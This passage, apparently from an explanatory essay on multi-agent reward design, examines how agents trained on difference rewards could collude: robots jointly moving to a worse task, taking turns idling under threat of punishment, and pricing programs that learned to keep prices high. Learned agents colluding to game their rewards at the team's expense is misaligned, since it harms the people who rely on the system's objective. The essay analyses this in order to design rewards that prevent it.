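Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an auction for two items, A and B. One bidder values A at 6, another values B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The first two bidders win, for a total value of 11. Without the bidder for A, the third bidder would win both items and the others' total value would be 9, but with the bidder for A it is 5. The bidder for A therefore pays 9 − 5 = 4 and gains 6 − 4 = 2. This gain equals the total value with that bidder, 11, minus the total without it, 9.

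The bidder's payoff is a difference reward with the bidder's absence as the default. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) states that this holds only if the agents' actions are reports of their preferences and G is the sum of the agents' values. The condition matters because the auction reassigns the items when a bidder leaves. If the difference reward kept the assignment fixed, item A would go unused, and the bidder for A would get 11 − 5 = 6 instead of 2.

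Under VCG, no participant can gain by being the only one to lie, whatever the others report. Economists call this incentive compatibility, and Wolpert and Lawson describe alignment as an extension of it. Neither property covers groups that act together.

#### Two supporters of a bad project

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, give an example with three people voting on a project worth −3 to one of them and 1 to each of the other two. If everyone is truthful, the total is −1 and the project doesn't go ahead.

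If one supporter reports 3 instead of 1, the reported total becomes 1 and the project goes ahead. Because that report changes the decision, the supporter must pay the others' reported loss of 2 for a project worth only 1 to that supporter. If both supporters report 3, neither pays anything, because removing either one's report leaves a total of zero, which is enough for the project to go ahead. Each supporter gains 1, while the three people together lose 1. As with the robots, each supporter's higher report reduces the amount subtracted from the other's payoff.

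The supporters do take a risk. If the opponent reports −5, the project still goes ahead, but each supporter has to pay 2.

Green and Laffont prove that no rule can always choose the best outcome, make truthful reports best for each individual and resist coalitions of a given size, whatever size above one the designer picks. Even a designer who worries only about groups of five can't have a rule with all three properties.

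They also found that small coalitions become less of a problem in large populations. In their model, where people's values come from a normal distribution, it becomes very unlikely as the population grows that any coalition smaller than about its square root can gain more than a fixed amount per member. One reason is that a few votes among many seldom decide the outcome. This doesn't necessarily protect a large team of robots, because two robots in the same aisle can affect each other strongly however many others work elsewhere.

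A coalition might also break up because its members cheat each other, so a weaker form of coalition-proofness requires a rule to resist only the joint deviations that members would keep to. Peleg and Sudhölter report a 1998 result by Peleg that pivotal mechanisms, the kind in the voting example, fail even this weaker test. Safronov's *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (2018) proposes a rule to resist group deviations and mentions real auctions in which bidders jointly understated their bids.

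#### What carries over to teams of agents

The impossibility proof concerns outcomes judged by what participants report, so it doesn't rule out a safe reward for robots. In the voting example, the closest equivalent of a team reward would give each supporter the project's value to that person plus everyone else's reported values. Two supporters could still gain by exaggerating together: if both reported 100, each would receive 1 + 100 − 3 = 98. The designer of a robot team usually measures G directly, so the robots can't inflate the team reward by exaggerating.

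In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) conclude that, under their conditions for resisting coalitions, people's contributions to a public good can depend only on how much of the good is provided. This resembles the case for the team reward, which depends only on the value of G that the team achieves.

Safronov's rule instead makes each pair of agents compensate each other for their effects on one another, so all the money stays within the group. VCG payments generally don't balance (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2013, *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*), just as difference rewards don't add up to G. Safronov's rule also guarantees truthful agents the average payoff they would get from the best outcomes, whatever the others do. A coalition can't take anything from truthful outsiders or raise the total above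 its maximum, so it has nothing to gain on average. But the guarantee assumes that each agent's values are private and independent of everyone else's, and it isn't clear what would correspond to such values for robots that share a task.

### Which learners could get there

Consider first two robots that learn independently and choose their actions without remembering earlier rounds. Suppose robot 2 restocks with probability p and otherwise carries. Robot 1's average rewards are then:

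| Robot 1's action | Difference reward | Team reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restock | 4 − 3p | 4 + 6p |
| Carry | 5 − 10p | 5 − p |

With either reward, restocking is better for robot 1 by 7p − 1, so robot 1 does worse by restocking only if robot 2 carries more than six times as often as it restocks. The case for restocking is even stronger if robot 2 sometimes idles. Independent learners can still get stuck carrying the crate, as they can at any poor equilibrium, but difference rewards give them no added incentive to carry it.

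Robots that can communicate could agree to switch together. They wouldn't need a way to enforce the agreement, because once both carry the crate, neither gains by going back to restocking alone.

#### One policy for both robots

A designer can also cause the problem by training for the sum of the private rewards. Suppose both robots use the same policy, which restocks with probability x and otherwise carries. Their average difference reward and the team's average G are

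$$\bar D(x) = 7x^2 - 11x + 5, \qquad \bar G(x) = 7x^2 - 2x + 5$$

At x = 0.5, a small increase in x lowers the average difference reward but raises G. A search that tries small changes to the shared policy and keeps those that raise the average difference reward will therefore end at x = 0, with both robots at the crate. The same search on G will end at x = 1.

This happens because any change to a shared policy is a joint deviation, in which all the robots that use the policy change at once. Sharing a policy is safe here if the algorithm adjusts the probability of each robot's action using only that robot's own reward, as a standard policy gradient can. The average update then points in the same direction as it would with the team reward.

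#### Patience and repeated meetings

A robot that anticipates how its partner learns might go to the crate first and wait. While waiting, it would lose 6 per round compared with restocking together. But its partner earns 5 for helping with the crate and only 4 for restocking alone, so the partner should eventually follow. After that, the first robot would gain 4 per round over restocking together. If the partner took ten rounds to switch, the first robot would recover its losses after another 15. Under the team reward, it would have no reason to try this, because both robots already receive the highest possible reward when they restock together.

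Robots that meet repeatedly and remember what happened have another option, which is to take turns idling. The robot that restocks alone earns 9 and the idle one earns 0, for an average of 4.5 each, while G falls only from 10 to 9. The idle robot could earn 1 by working during its turn off. Its partner can discourage this by refusing to idle ever again, which would leave both with 1 per round. The threat works if

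$$\frac{9\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor per round. The left side is the idle robot's return if it keeps to the arrangement, and the right side is its return if it breaks it. The condition holds whenever γ is at least 1/8, so even fairly impatient robots could keep the arrangement going.

### Evidence from pricing programs

The best-known experiments on learned collusion come from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning to train pricing programs in a simulated market where the same firms competed repeatedly. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one firm cut its price, the others responded by lowering theirs for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices.

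So independent learners can learn to collude if they are able to respond to each other's past actions. A firm in a cartel is tempted to undercut the others, which is why the punishments matter. The robots that take turns idling face a similar temptation, whereas the robots at the crate need no punishments. The experiments therefore make turn-taking more plausible, but they are only indirect evidence about teams with difference rewards, because each program was rewarded with its own firm's profit.

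No one appears to have published a direct test of whether agents trained on difference rewards learn to collude. The agents in Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 bar experiments formed no lasting cartel, but they couldn't recognise or punish one another.

A direct test could train the same agents on the team reward and on difference rewards, let them communicate or remember past rounds, and compare how often they end up at the crate. *Colosseum* (2026) defines a suitable measure of collusion, which is how much a group's joint choice lowers the team objective compared with what the same system achieves without collusion. For the two robots, this would be 5. The test would still need the comparison with the team reward, because agents can also end up at the crate through poor learning.

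### Rewarding a group as one agent

Green and Laffont point out that if the designer knows which coalitions exist, treating each one as a single agent makes truthful reports optimal again. The equivalent for learning agents is a difference reward for a whole group S:

$$D_S = G(a) - G(c_S,a_{-S})$$

The subtracted term is calculated with every member of S taking its default action, and every member receives the same reward. The two robots would each receive 10 − 0 = 10 for restocking and 5 − 0 = 5 for carrying the crate, so they would prefer to restock. In a one-shot game, the members cannot change the subtracted term, either alone or together.

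Rewarding agents as a group lowers learnability, because the subtraction removes only the noise from agents outside the group. In the earlier example, where G was the sum of contributions from 101 agents, an agent rewarded individually needed one trial of each action to find the better one. By the same calculation, it would need 8 trials of each in a group of two, 80 in a group of 11 and 800 if the group were the whole team.

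The designer may not have to give every member the pair's difference reward. If only robot 1 receives it, robot 1 loses 5 when both move to the crate, so it has no reason to agree to the move. Robot 2 can keep its own less noisy reward. Mixing the team reward into both robots' difference rewards also removes the incentive for the joint move here if the team reward's weight is above 4/9.

#### Groups in a data network

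In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank used group difference rewards to reduce total delay in simulated networks. Each learner controlled one router's traffic to one destination, and all learners with the same destination formed a group. The group's reward was based on the total delay minus the delay with that group's traffic removed from the record. Packets carried running totals of these differences, which the destination sent back to the routers.

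The comparison routers used full information about recent loads to send traffic along the route that was fastest for that traffic. The table shows average delays under heavy traffic over 50 runs.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route, full knowledge | 2.17 | 6.94 |
| Group reward, full knowledge | 1.93 | 6.35 |
| Group reward, learned from local observations | 2.06 | 6.82 |

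Across two networks and three levels of traffic, the learned version closed an average of 36% of the gap between the fastest-route method and the group reward with full knowledge. It wasn't purely local, because each router chose at random between its own preferred path and the one picked by the fastest-route method. The experiment is good evidence that group rewards can work in practice. But Wolpert and colleagues didn't compare them with individual difference rewards, so it doesn't show whether grouping prevented harmful joint deviations or only added noise.

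#### Choosing the groups

Wolpert and colleagues suggest grouping the agents that affect each other most. That would put the two robots together, since each one's choice strongly affects what the other can achieve. Choosing groups is harder when the designer doesn't know which agents might act together, or when the partners change from day to day. Larger groups cover more of the possible coalitions, but they make each member's reward noisier.

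Groups can also gain together at the team's expense. If each robot in the example stands for a group of ten with its own group reward, both groups still earn 1 for restocking and 5 for carrying the crate. Only a group of all 20 robots removes the incentive for both to switch, and if there are no other agents, its members again receive the team reward with all its noise.
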